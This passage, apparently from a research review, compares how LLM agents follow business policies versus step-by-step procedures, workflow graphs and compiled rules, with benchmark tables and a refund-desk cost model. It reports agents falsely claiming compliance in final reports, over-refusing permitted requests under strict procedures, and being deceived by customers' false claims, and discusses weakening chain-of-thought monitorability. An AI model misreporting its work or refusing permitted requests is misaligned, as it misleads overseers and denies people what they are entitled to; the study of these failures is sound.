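| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% | 10.0% |
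| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

A month earlier, before the release of Fable 5, the best score was 21.9%, so figures like these can date quickly.

The researchers read failed runs and found that most fitted one of four patterns. In the first, the agent follows a request that breaks a standing rule. For example, one handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee at once. In every run they examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the order, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one run, at its highest effort, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none and went ahead.

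Agents also carry out a check and then ignore the result. A finance handbook requires a manager's approval for items over $5,000, but a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, flagged the item and looked up five people to find out who had approved it. Partway through its reasoning, it mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item.

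In other runs the agent skips the check and acts as if it had passed. A pharmacy handbook requires staff to hold any request to an insurer if the patient's laboratory result is more than six months old. One result was a day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, although the date was in the file's name. The kettle had also missed its limit by one day, but here the handbook gave an explicit rule, and the agent only had to read a date.

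In the fourth pattern, which appeared in nearly every failed run, the agent claims compliance in its final report even though it broke the policy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, reported that it had handled the pharmacy case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Many of these reports cited the sections that the agent had broken.

Panavas and colleagues suggest that current models treat a handbook as one more source they have read, and that its influence fades as the task goes on. That fits many of the failures, but the dismissal rule was clearly still influencing GPT-5.5 when it searched for the authorisation. The paper doesn't count how many failures fit each pattern, so we can't tell from it which is the most common.

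More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Each of the ten models in the table had 260 runs at each effort setting. With more effort, seven models improved by three to eight runs, which could partly be chance. Two stayed the same, and GLM 5.2 got worse. The researchers think extra reasoning helps when an agent has failed to draw a conclusion, but not when it has failed to read something. In the finance case, the long reasoning caused the error.

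HANDBOOK.md shows that an agent can have a clear rule in front of it, quote it and still break it. Such an agent can't be relied on to apply a vaguer rule well. The paper doesn't test the argument from unforeseen cases, because the right answers had to be known for grading. Its handbooks also contain many procedures, so it doesn't test policies alone.

### Violations that cause no error

A tool can prevent some of these mistakes, but only if it checks that the request follows the policy. Many tools check only that a request is complete and refers to a real record. In the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, for example, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it. The agent gets no error message and may tell the customer that there was no problem.

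*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how often this happens and tested whether simple software can prevent it. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. That figure includes all silent mistakes, even those that broke no rule.

The researchers then added four checks, which run whenever the agent requests a change to a record. Each is a short program that compares the request with the database and one rule from the policy, then allows it or rejects it with a reason. The checks cover cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. The agent still plans its own work, so much less of the procedure is compiled than in a full workflow graph.

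With the checks in place, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment with three times as many runs, it rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent got right all five times rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, which suggests that stronger models also attempt forbidden changes. However, the GPT-5.2 result comes from a single experiment, and its margin of error runs from almost no gain to a gain of about 21 points.

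The checks varied widely in accuracy. In the researchers' audit, the cancellation check rejected 161 requests and was right every time, judging by the benchmark's model solutions, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42 rejections. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the improvement. But removing it from a set of five checks lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it. The audit is therefore better evidence of which checks were accurate than of which ones produced the gain.

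A check is most useful when a customer gives false information. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The check reads the actual time from the database, so the agent handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, compared with at most one of 16 without them. But a check can only reject an action, so the agent still has to work out what to do instead. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

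The benefit of extra checks also depends on the tools. The retail tools already enforce many of their own rules, and adding checks there reduced the agent's successes from 40 to 37 in 64 runs. One of the checks had a bug that blocked corrected requests. The researchers tested the airline checks on the same tasks they had developed them for, which weakens those results. They also didn't try repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt.

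This kind of software can enforce only rules it can check against the records. The refund desk could use it to block any payment on an order more than 30 days old, but no program can determine from a database whether the shop has treated someone fairly. If the manager wrote the date check the way step 3 was written, it would also bring back the original problem by blocking the refund for the late kettle, even after the agent had correctly worked out that it should give one.

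### Whether the reasoning can serve as a record

A shop that lets an agent use its judgement will sometimes need to explain a decision to a customer or an auditor. The agent's final report is a poor basis for that, because the agents in HANDBOOK.md often claimed to have followed rules they had broken. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is more informative. For example, it showed exactly where Claude Opus 4.8 confused the analyst with the controller.

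Written reasoning has limits as a record, though. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider monitoring it a promising way to oversee AI systems, but warn that this misses some misbehaviour and could become less useful if developers change how they build models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

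A log of tool calls and their results is safer because the surrounding software writes it, so the model can't embellish it. In the pharmacy case, the log contained no request to open the laboratory file, so the agent could not have made the check as the report implied. At the refund desk, a log would show whether the agent had looked up the courier's record before it paid.

It would not show why the agent offered one customer a voucher and another a refund. The shop has only the agent's explanation for the difference, but can test it. If the agent attributes the refund to the warehouse's mistake, the manager can rerun the case several times with the delay as the customer's fault and see whether the answer changes.

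## Experiments that compare procedures with policy text

To test whether the refund agent does better with six steps or two clauses, researchers would have to change only the guidance and keep the model, tools and customers the same. Few experiments do this. Most compare a policy alone with the same policy plus a procedure, or compare two ways of delivering the same procedure.

### A more detailed telecom policy

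Barres and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in June 2025, when they introduced τ²-Bench. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to talk a simulated customer through fixing their phone. Only the customer can operate the phone, for example by turning off airplane mode. The researchers wrote a second version of the policy that set out the workflow for each type of problem in more detail, and ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with both versions.

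The workflow version slightly improved performance in ordinary conversations and when the agent could operate the phone itself. It made both models do worse in another setting, where the agent also received the exact sequence of actions that would solve the problem. The researchers suggest that the extra instructions confused agents that already had the right plan, but they didn't test this. No real agent receives a perfect plan, but a capable model may work out a good one, so the result was an early hint that a procedure can make such a model perform worse.

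These models are now old, and GPT-4.1 solved only 34% of the telecom tasks under the original policy. That policy was also largely a procedure already, so the experiment compared a procedure with a more detailed one. Kang and colleagues counted 21 requirements in the policy's technical support manual, 20 of which depend on the order of the steps.

### A workflow graph with an outside verifier

In August 2026, Kang and colleagues tested their system, PolicyGuide, on the same benchmark. In PolicyGuide, a second model, the verifier, follows the conversation on a workflow graph and gives the agent its next step. The verifier tracks each of the customer's requests separately and resumes each one from the last node reached. Ordinary code, rather than either model, stores these positions.

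In one example, a customer asks for a particular flight and the agent immediately tries to book it. The verifier sends the agent back to ask for the customer's ID, then to look up the customer's details, then through the search, payment and baggage steps. It authorises the booking only after the customer confirms a summary.

The main experiment used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, with four attempts at each task. PolicyGuide raised pass^4 from the unaided agent's 0.19 to 0.61 on the telecom tasks and from 0.46 to 0.62 on the airline tasks. The increase on the retail tasks, from 0.60 to 0.61, could easily be chance.

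The structure of the policies probably explains much of this. The retail policy mostly lists conditions that an agent can check in any order just before it acts, while a telecom repair is a long sequence in which an agent can easily get lost. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same group, checks the agent only when the agent tries to change a record. It barely helped on the telecom tasks, with a pass^4 of 0.20. Many of those repairs happen entirely on the customer's phone, so the agent may never make a change for PolicyGuard to check.

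Unlike an unaided agent, PolicyGuide uses a graph as well as the policy text and has a separate verifier that tracks progress. The researchers tested these two differences separately on all 50 airline tasks and on subsets of 40 retail and 40 telecom tasks. The table shows pass^4.

| Guidance | Who tracks progress | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Agent | 0.46 | 0.575 | 0.25 |
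| Graph in the agent's prompt | Agent | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| Policy text | Verifier | 0.52 | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| Graph | Verifier | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

On the telecom tasks, the unaided agent got 10 of the 40 right every time. Adding the graph to its prompt raised that to 13, and adding a verifier that read the raw policy instead raised it to 14. Using both the graph and a verifier raised it to 27. The graph was therefore much more useful to a verifier that recorded its position than to an agent that also had to talk to the customer.

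On the retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt cut the number of tasks the agent always got right from 23 to 14. The graph itself can't have been badly wrong, because the same graph used with the verifier produced the best retail result, 29 tasks. Kang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The graph may have made a fairly simple policy harder to follow, since it uses 104 nodes to represent only 28 requirements.

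This agrees with the STAGE experiments, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the benefit of a correct graph once it had to choose its own route. A manager who compiles the refund policy and pastes the result into the agent's prompt may gain little or nothing, despite having done most of the work.

The comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. Moving the graph into the agent's prompt also removed the reminders, the stored position and the block on unauthorised changes, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. The verifier with the graph could also read the original policy. With only 40 tasks, the difference between 13 and 14 is too small to be meaningful, but the increase from 14 to 27 is much harder to attribute to chance.

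### Right answers and proper steps

Pass^4 also does not capture one benefit of putting the graph in the prompt. Two of the researchers independently worked out the steps each telecom task required and their order, then agreed on a final list. They used it to check all 160 runs of each version of the system.

| Version | Successful runs | Successful runs with every required step in order |
|---|---|---|
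| Unaided agent | 79 | 28 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
| Verifier with policy text | 104 | 68 |
| Verifier with graph | 142 | 90 |

The agent solved no more problems with the graph in its prompt than without it, but it followed the proper steps in more than twice as many runs. That might be worthwhile to a business that has to show an auditor how it reached each decision. But even the full system broke the required procedure in 52 of its 142 successes.

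The verifier also made the agent harder to deceive. In 20 airline tasks, a simulated customer made false claims to get something the policy forbids. These attempts worked 20% of the time against the unaided agent, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide requires a tool result before it accepts a fact about eligibility. In the refund desk example, the customer who blames the courier on day 45 uses the same tactic.

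In 10 of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecom runs, its verifier mistakenly directed the agent to transfer the customer to a person, even though the policy contained a repair the agent could have tried.

### Evidence for putting the whole procedure in the prompt

In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026), Dennis, Diamond and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about outside control. They drew flowcharts for travel booking, Zoom support, and insurance claims. One agent had the entire flowchart in its prompt. The other ran under LangGraph, a widely used program for controlling agents, which showed it the instructions for one node at a time. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had 200 simulated conversations per task.

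| Subject | Nodes | Failures with whole flowchart | Failures with LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% |

Many of the LangGraph failures began at a branch, where the model had to choose the next node from the conversation so far. A wrong choice could make the agent skip a whole phase or loop. In one travel conversation, the agent asked the same question three times before it offered any options. STAGE guards against such mistakes more strictly by requiring the model to support each finding with evidence. The LangGraph results are therefore evidence against one method of external control, but they don't show that all such control is harmful.

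The scoring is also weaker than in τ²-Bench, because a language model rated each conversation and no program checked whether the right booking or claim ended up in a database. Claude Sonnet was the main judge and might have favoured the agent that wrote more freely. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score everything, and its scores favoured the whole flowchart in 11 of 15 comparisons and LangGraph in none.

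Both agents had a procedure, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would have worked better. It does show that a capable model can follow a flowchart from its prompt, at least when it only has to manage a conversation. The GPT 5.4 agent that did worse on the retail tasks had a larger graph than any in this experiment, and it had to change customers' orders as well as talk to customers.

### The same procedure, one step at a time

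*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, October 2026) reports a larger comparison, using tasks from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a test built at Amazon. Experts there drafted procedures for 12 areas of business, such as registering patients or classifying dangerous goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tidied the text and generated more than 2,000 cases with matching tools, and the experts checked the results. The tools return stored answers, so every agent gets the same information. Some procedures deliberately contain vague instructions or come with tools that the agent doesn't need.

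In Nandi and colleagues' own tests, the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. The best combination of model and agent design got every patient registration right but fewer than 60% of the "know your business" cases, which involve verifying companies. Newer models sometimes did worse. With one agent design, Claude Opus 4 averaged 72.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 68.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 63.3%. Removing 20 irrelevant tools raised Sonnet 4.5's score on a video task from 20.8% to 37%.

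Schabert and Peters kept the text of each procedure the same and changed how the agent received it. Either the whole text was in the prompt, or a server released one step, waited for the agent to report what it had done, and then released the next. They ran 15,475 trials in July and August 2026 with four models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four. Each model tried each task once with each method, so the results don't measure pass^k.

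Their lenient measure counts a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools the procedure required, in any order. The table covers 12 procedures, with the result for the whole text before each arrow and the result for step-by-step delivery after it.

| Model | Adherent runs | Runs both correct and adherent | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
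| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Every model followed the procedure more often when given it in steps. The small model also gave more answers that were both correct and reached by following the procedure. About two-thirds of this gain came from answers it had previously reached by a shortcut, and the rise in its total number of correct answers could be due to chance. According to Schabert and Peters, the small model could carry out individual steps but often failed to keep track of a long document. The three larger models became slightly less accurate.

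The shortcuts were most common in "know your business". With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that weren't adherent. With step-by-step delivery, that share fell to 8% for Ministral and zero for the others. The measure shows only that the agents in these non-adherent runs called fewer than half of the required tools, although the paper's introduction describes them as skipping every required check.

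This is less clearly an improvement when accuracy is considered, because DeepSeek's correct answers in that domain fell from 73 to 35 out of 90. The number it reached properly barely changed, from 37 to 35, so the server blocked shortcuts without helping the agent reach more correct answers the proper way. That is still progress for a bank with a legal duty to check its customers, since a lucky guess doesn't fulfil the duty, but a business that only cares about the answer would have preferred the agent that took shortcuts.

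Results also varied with the type of procedure. The share of correct and adherent runs rose by an average of 39.8 points on a fraud-detection procedure that agents had often abandoned, with DeepSeek rising from 9% to 68%. But the average share fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14 points on the harder of two procedures for detecting abuse of referral schemes. Video classification and the harder referral procedure both have many branches. The server released steps in a fixed order regardless of what the agent found, so the agent had to work out which branch applied without seeing what came next. Code that chose the next step from the agent's findings, as in a workflow graph, might avoid these losses, but Schabert and Peters didn't test that.

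Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial because the software sent the growing conversation to the model again at every step. Storing the repeated text, which many providers allow, would reduce the difference.

### What limits the step-by-step results

The rise in adherence depends partly on the definition of adherence. If a run counts as adherent only when it uses every expected tool, adherence falls slightly with step-by-step delivery for the two strongest models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters note that the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs, so neither definition is fully reliable.

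The preparation also favoured step-by-step delivery. The researchers corrected faults in the procedures after reading the records of step-by-step trials, but did not do the same for the version in the prompt. In one customer-service procedure, the agent reached the test for "escalated" before the test for "resolved", so it escalated cases it had already solved. Reordering the tests cut the disadvantage of step-by-step delivery from 14 points to 4. The researchers then reported results on the same set of tasks.

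They also left out one procedure, for inspecting packages in a warehouse, because a simulated barcode tool gave the wrong result in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 45% on this procedure when it followed the steps. With the whole procedure in its prompt it scored 57%, because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the case data. Schabert and Peters rightly see this as a warning that accuracy can hide shortcuts. It also shows that an agent that follows a procedure closely will repeat the mistakes of a faulty source, which the agent with more freedom could work around.

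### Rewriting the procedure

How people word a procedure may matter more than how software delivers it. Schabert and Peters tested four versions with DeepSeek V3.2 on 12 procedures:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text in the prompt | 60.8% |
| Original text plus a description of the tools | 61.5% |
| Rewritten text in the prompt | 82.6% |
| Rewritten text, one step at a time | 78.0% |

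The rewritten text names the tool and information needed for each step, gives exact thresholds, and covers unusual cases. It also uses keywords such as MUST and SHOULD, but adding these alone made almost no difference in early trials. At the refund desk, "check that the order is recent" would become an instruction to look up the order by its number, compare its date with today's, and refuse the refund if more than 30 days have passed.

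About four of the 22 points gained came from shortcuts, because the clearer rules sometimes let the agent predict the answer without calling the tools. The share of correct answers from non-adherent runs rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Some of the remaining gain may come from corrections that the researchers made using the same tasks. Even so, the improvement is several times larger than any average effect of delivering the steps one by one.

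*DataFlow-Harness* (2026) points to the same explanation. It gave a coding agent written procedures for building data pipelines. On tasks that depended on unstated knowledge of the field, success rose from 18 to 29 of 30 runs. The procedures added little where the tool descriptions already made the right order clear. Much of a procedure's value may therefore come from the facts someone had to find out to write it. A business could add many of those facts to its policy instead, but none of these experiments tried that.

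Explicit wording does nothing for the kettle that arrived on day 31. It only makes the refusal more certain.

### Refusing requests that the rules allow

An agent can also obey its rules while refusing requests that they permit, so a test that contains only forbidden requests would give a perfect score to an agent that refused everything. SOPBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, includes both permitted and forbidden requests in seven areas of customer service. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) used it in September to compare four arrangements with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

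| Guidance | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each action | 24% | 98% |
| Compiled rules | 90% | 98% |

Their own system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into a small program that reads the agent's tool calls in order. For example, if the agent tries to pay a refund before anyone has approved it, the program rejects the call and returns a message identifying the missing step. The check doesn't use a model, so the same actions always get the same result.

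Putting the procedure in the prompt stopped most forbidden actions, but it also made the agent refuse more than a third of permitted requests. The second model refused about three quarters of them. Longer procedures made the problem worse. The agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 87% of permitted requests when there were one or two conditions to satisfy, but only 18% when there were ten or more. The agent under compiled rules completed all of the permitted requests with ten or more conditions. At the refund desk, the agent would be refusing people who were entitled to their money, and many of them would probably never complain.

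Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, blocked only 45% of forbidden requests with the procedure in its prompt, while the compiled rules still blocked 98%. The rules could not make it better at helping customers, and under them it completed 68% of permitted requests, compared with 90% for the stronger model.

These results probably overstate how well the compiled rules would work in practice. SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, so Xiao and colleagues didn't have to interpret nearly as much vague prose as a real business would. Two of them also work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. When they replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, the rules caught only about 75%, and the rest fell outside what the rules covered.

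### How the benefit depends on the model

In Schabert and Peters's experiment, the weakest model gained from tighter control and the strongest ones lost slightly. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they gave their airline graph to other models. PolicyGuide raised pass^4 from 0.48 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude also reached 0.78 with PolicyGuard, so the graph added nothing to a simple check on changes to records. Trials of written protocols in intensive care have similarly shown less benefit in units that were already well staffed.

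Weaker models do not always gain more from procedures. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) gave models a five-step procedure and measured how much it changed their scores before any special training. The smallest version of Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 7.5 points lower with the procedure. The 2-billion version scored 6 points higher, the 4-billion version scored 1 point lower, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3 points higher. The proposed explanation is that the smallest model made new mistakes at each step, the 2-billion model benefited from checks it would otherwise have skipped, and the 4-billion model could already do most of the tasks directly. This explanation is untested, and the changes for the 4-billion model and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small.

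How much a model gains from a procedure seems to depend more on its ability at the particular task than on its general ability. GPT 5.4 is a strong model by most standards, but without help it got only 19% of the telecom tasks right in all four attempts, so it had a lot to gain from something that tracked which step it was on. A procedure will help little if the model can't carry out the individual steps or already does the whole job reliably. The refund desk's manager would do best to run the agent on the policy alone first and see where it fails.

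None of these experiments tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The most recent experiments mostly used cheaper or openly available models, so how much a procedure would help a leading model is still largely a guess.

### Cases that the procedure was written to cover

Nearly all of these tests use cases that the procedure's writers had in mind, which favours procedures. Barres and colleagues had language models draft the telecom policy from the tasks and their solutions. Nandi and colleagues generated their cases from the procedures. Kang and colleagues compiled their graphs from the same policies that determine the right answers. Such tests can measure how much a procedure helps when it fits, but they include no case like the late kettle, where following the procedure correctly gives a bad result.

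*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that in September. A model wrote two plans for each task, one useful and one plausible but misleading, and a separate checker confirmed that neither gave away the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 then attempted tasks in mathematics, programming, web research and tool use with the useful plan, the misleading plan or no plan.

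Good plans raised scores in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and bad plans lowered them in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. The largest loss was in mathematics, where Gemini solved 76.7% of the problems without a plan and 33.3% with a bad one. The gain from good plans didn't predict the loss from bad ones. On the tool-use tasks, GLM 5.2 gained 16.8 points from good plans and lost 2.3 to bad ones, while Gemini gained 5.9 and lost 8.8. A business therefore can't tell how much a wrong procedure would hurt its agent by measuring only how much a correct one helps.

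The researchers also tried plans that began well and then either stopped or became misleading. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the agent did worse when the plan continued with bad advice than when it ended. On tool use, plans that stopped partway did about as well as complete ones, or slightly better. This suggests that people writing procedures should leave a step out rather than guess at it.

These were plans for single tasks, and the bad ones were deliberately wrong. An outdated refund procedure would be wrong for only a few customers, which may make the error harder for an agent to notice. Scores in mathematics, programming and web research differ by multiples of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 tasks in each, so the smaller differences may come from a single task.

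| Experiment | What varied | Model | Result | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, 2025 | Detail of the telecom policy | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | More detail helped slightly, but hurt when the agent also had the correct plan | How a policy without steps would do |
| Kang and colleagues, August 2026 | Policy text or graph; agent or verifier tracking progress | GPT 5.4 | Telecom pass^4 rose from 0.25 to 0.675 with graph and verifier; retail fell from 0.575 to 0.35 with the graph in the prompt | Which part of the verifier's work matters most |
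| Dennis and colleagues, April 2026 | Whole flowchart or one node at a time | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fewer failures with the whole flowchart | Whether code that controls branches more tightly would do better |
| Schabert and Peters, October 2026 | Whole procedure or one step at a time | Ministral 3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5 | Higher adherence for all; more properly reached answers for the small model; slightly lower accuracy for the others | Results when software chooses the branch |
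| Schabert and Peters, October 2026 | Original or rewritten procedure | DeepSeek V3.2 | Correct answers rose from 60.8% to 82.6% | The gain on tasks that played no part in correcting the text |
| Xiao and colleagues, September 2026 | No procedure, prompt, model judge or compiled rules | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt and judge blocked many permitted requests; compiled rules blocked few | How well the method works on vague prose |
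| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Good, bad or no plan | Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM 5.2 | Good plans helped in 8 of 12 comparisons; bad plans hurt in all 12 | The effect of a procedure that is wrong only for a few cases |

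## What each method costs and when writing a procedure pays

The shop's choice between a procedure and a policy is much like the one lawmakers make between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers must find out in advance which speeds are dangerous. Standards usually take more work to apply, because every driver has to judge what is excessive on a particular road, and a court may have to judge it again later. Lawmakers do their work once, while drivers and courts repeat theirs, so a rule tends to save work overall when the same situation comes up often. A standard suits situations that are rare or vary a lot.

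Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what lawmakers intend if they can easily find out what the law requires, which is another reason to prefer rules. The shop's customers benefit in the same way when they know that the 30 days run from the order. The benefit is less certain for an agent, since models in the HANDBOOK.md tests often broke explicit rules.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, explains that lawmakers choose separately how finely to distinguish between cases and whether to settle those distinctions beforehand or leave them to a court. A rule can therefore be very detailed. The manager's six steps fail the customer with the late kettle because they are crude, and the nine-node graph handles her case with an extra branch. But detail costs money, so each extra branch has to cover a case that comes up often enough to justify the work.

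### How many cases it takes

Let V be the cost of writing and verifying a procedure, and M the cost of maintaining it over its life. Let c_r be the cost of reasoning through one case from the policy, and c_p the cost of running the procedure on one case. For N cases, the policy costs N × c_r and the procedure costs V + M + N × c_p. The two totals are equal when

N = (V + M) / (c_r − c_p)

Suppose the shop spends $4,000 on writing and checking its procedure and $1,000 on upkeep (all figures here are invented). Each case costs $0.40 with reasoning and $0.02 with the procedure. At a saving of $0.38 a case, the procedure breaks even after about 13,160 cases, or just over 13 months at 1,000 returns a month. If the shop changes its returns policy after a year and has to start again, it will have lost $440 on the procedure.

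The formula gives no useful answer if running the procedure costs as much as reasoning from the policy. Steps in plain code are cheap to run, but a model that carries out a procedure may use more tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) than one that has only the policy. BMO's workflow graphs cost up to 14 times as much per case as a single agent, and Schabert and Peters found that releasing a procedure one step at a time more than doubled its cost. Procedures like these can recover their cost only by preventing mistakes.

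### Adding the cost of mistakes

Let E_r and E_p be the expected cost of errors per case, which is the error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error. The break-even count becomes

N = (V + M) / (c_r + E_r − c_p − E_p)

Suppose a mistake costs the shop an average of $20 in wrong payments, complaints and lost business. If the agent gets 3% of cases wrong with the policy and 1% with the procedure, the procedure saves another $0.40 a case, and the break-even count falls to about 6,400.

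Now suppose that late parcels are common, so that the agent gets 4% of cases wrong with the procedure and only 2% with the policy. At $20 a mistake, the extra mistakes cost $0.40 a case, which is more than the $0.38 the procedure saves in running costs. The procedure therefore loses $0.02 a case and never breaks even. At that cost per mistake, it saves money only if its error rate is less than 1.9 percentage points above the policy's.

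Realistic values for E_p are hard to find. Most experiments comparing procedures with policies used cases that the procedure covered, so their values are probably too low. A procedure's mistakes also tend to affect the same kind of customer. The shop can fix all of them by changing one node, but only after someone notices the pattern.

The calculation should also include the cost of referrals to staff. If each referral costs $8, a graph that refers an extra 5% of cases adds an average of $0.40 per case, which is again more than the graph saves.

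### Compiled AI

The largest savings come from removing the model from most of the work. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define such a system in *Compiled AI*. A model writes the program once, before any cases arrive. Ordinary code then controls how each case is handled and calls a model only for narrow tasks with a fixed answer format. Every program must pass a series of checks before anyone uses it.

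A person first describes the workflow in a structured file. The system selects tested templates for routine jobs such as database access, and the model writes 20 to 50 lines of business logic to go inside them. Software then scans the code for security flaws, checks its syntax and data types, runs it on test data in isolation, and compares its output with known correct answers. If the code fails any of these checks, the model receives the error message and tries again.

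The researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on 400 tasks from a public benchmark, which involve choosing the right software function for a request and filling in its details. Writing a program took about 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request, so a program would save tokens overall after about 17 requests. The program responded in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for the model. The system produced a correct program for 384 of the tasks, and the accuracy check caught the other 16 before deployment.

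The figure of 17 is one number divided by the other. The system wrote a separate program for each of the 400 tasks, and the researchers appear to have judged each program on the request that prompted it. The test therefore shows little about how a program would handle its seventeenth request, which might be worded quite differently.

The second test used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and varied layouts. Programs that relied only on text patterns found 20.3% of the key fields and did worst on amounts of money and customers' names. When the fixed program called the model to read each field, accuracy rose to 80.0%, the same as the model alone. The combined design was more accurate than the model alone on the individual lines of an invoice, at 80.4% against 74.5%. Its typical time was 2.7 seconds, less than half the model's, but retries on about a tenth of the invoices pushed the average above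 ten seconds. Since every invoice still needs a model, the break-even figure of 17 doesn't apply here.

Trooskens and colleagues recommend pure code when every step has a definite answer, code with limited model calls when some steps require understanding, and an agent when the steps are not known in advance. A refund desk belongs in the second group because a model has to interpret what customers write.

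*Auto* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much agent work is regular enough to compile. In a sample of 560 steps, the model gave consistent answers in 87.1%. It was fully consistent when sorting and extracting information, but only 17.5% of the time when writing free-text summaries. One step that assigned priorities was consistent 92.5% of the time, still too variable for a program to reproduce exactly.

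### Workflows compiled from past runs

A business may already have records, called traces, of an agent doing the job. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) uses traces in place of a written procedure. Its compiler, which is itself an agent, classifies each step as plain code, a bounded decision or open-ended writing. In a bounded decision, a model picks from a declared list, as in BMO's graphs. Open-ended writing can never determine which step comes next.

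They tested three everyday tasks in a simulated set of phone apps, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both the original agent and the compiler. The first task is to follow every artist in a given genre who has a minimum number of followers. The second is to move one alarm and turn off the rest, and the third is to delete songs released before or after a given year. The table gives costs in US cents, and the cost of building a workflow includes the agent runs that supplied the traces.

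| Task | Steps in code | Model decisions | Cost to build | Agent, per run | Workflow, per run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 19 | 1 | 11.0 | 0.225 | 0.002 | 50 runs |
| Alarms | 14 | 2 | 6.3 | 0.157 | 0.003 | 41 runs |
| Songs | 13 | 0 | 12.6 | 0.411 | 0 | 31 runs |

The song workflow did not need a model because code could read the year and the word "before" or "after" from the request. The artist workflow needed a model to match the request to one of the genres in the app. The alarm workflow used one model to identify the alarm and another to decide whether to move it earlier or later. None of the three workflows included open-ended writing.

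On 30 requests that the compiler had not seen, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent 29 times. The typical workflow run cost 98 times less than the agent's and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Most of the saving came from not sending a growing record back to the model at every step. When the researchers used a large model for the bounded decisions, the workflow's cost rose sevenfold but was still a twentieth of the agent's.

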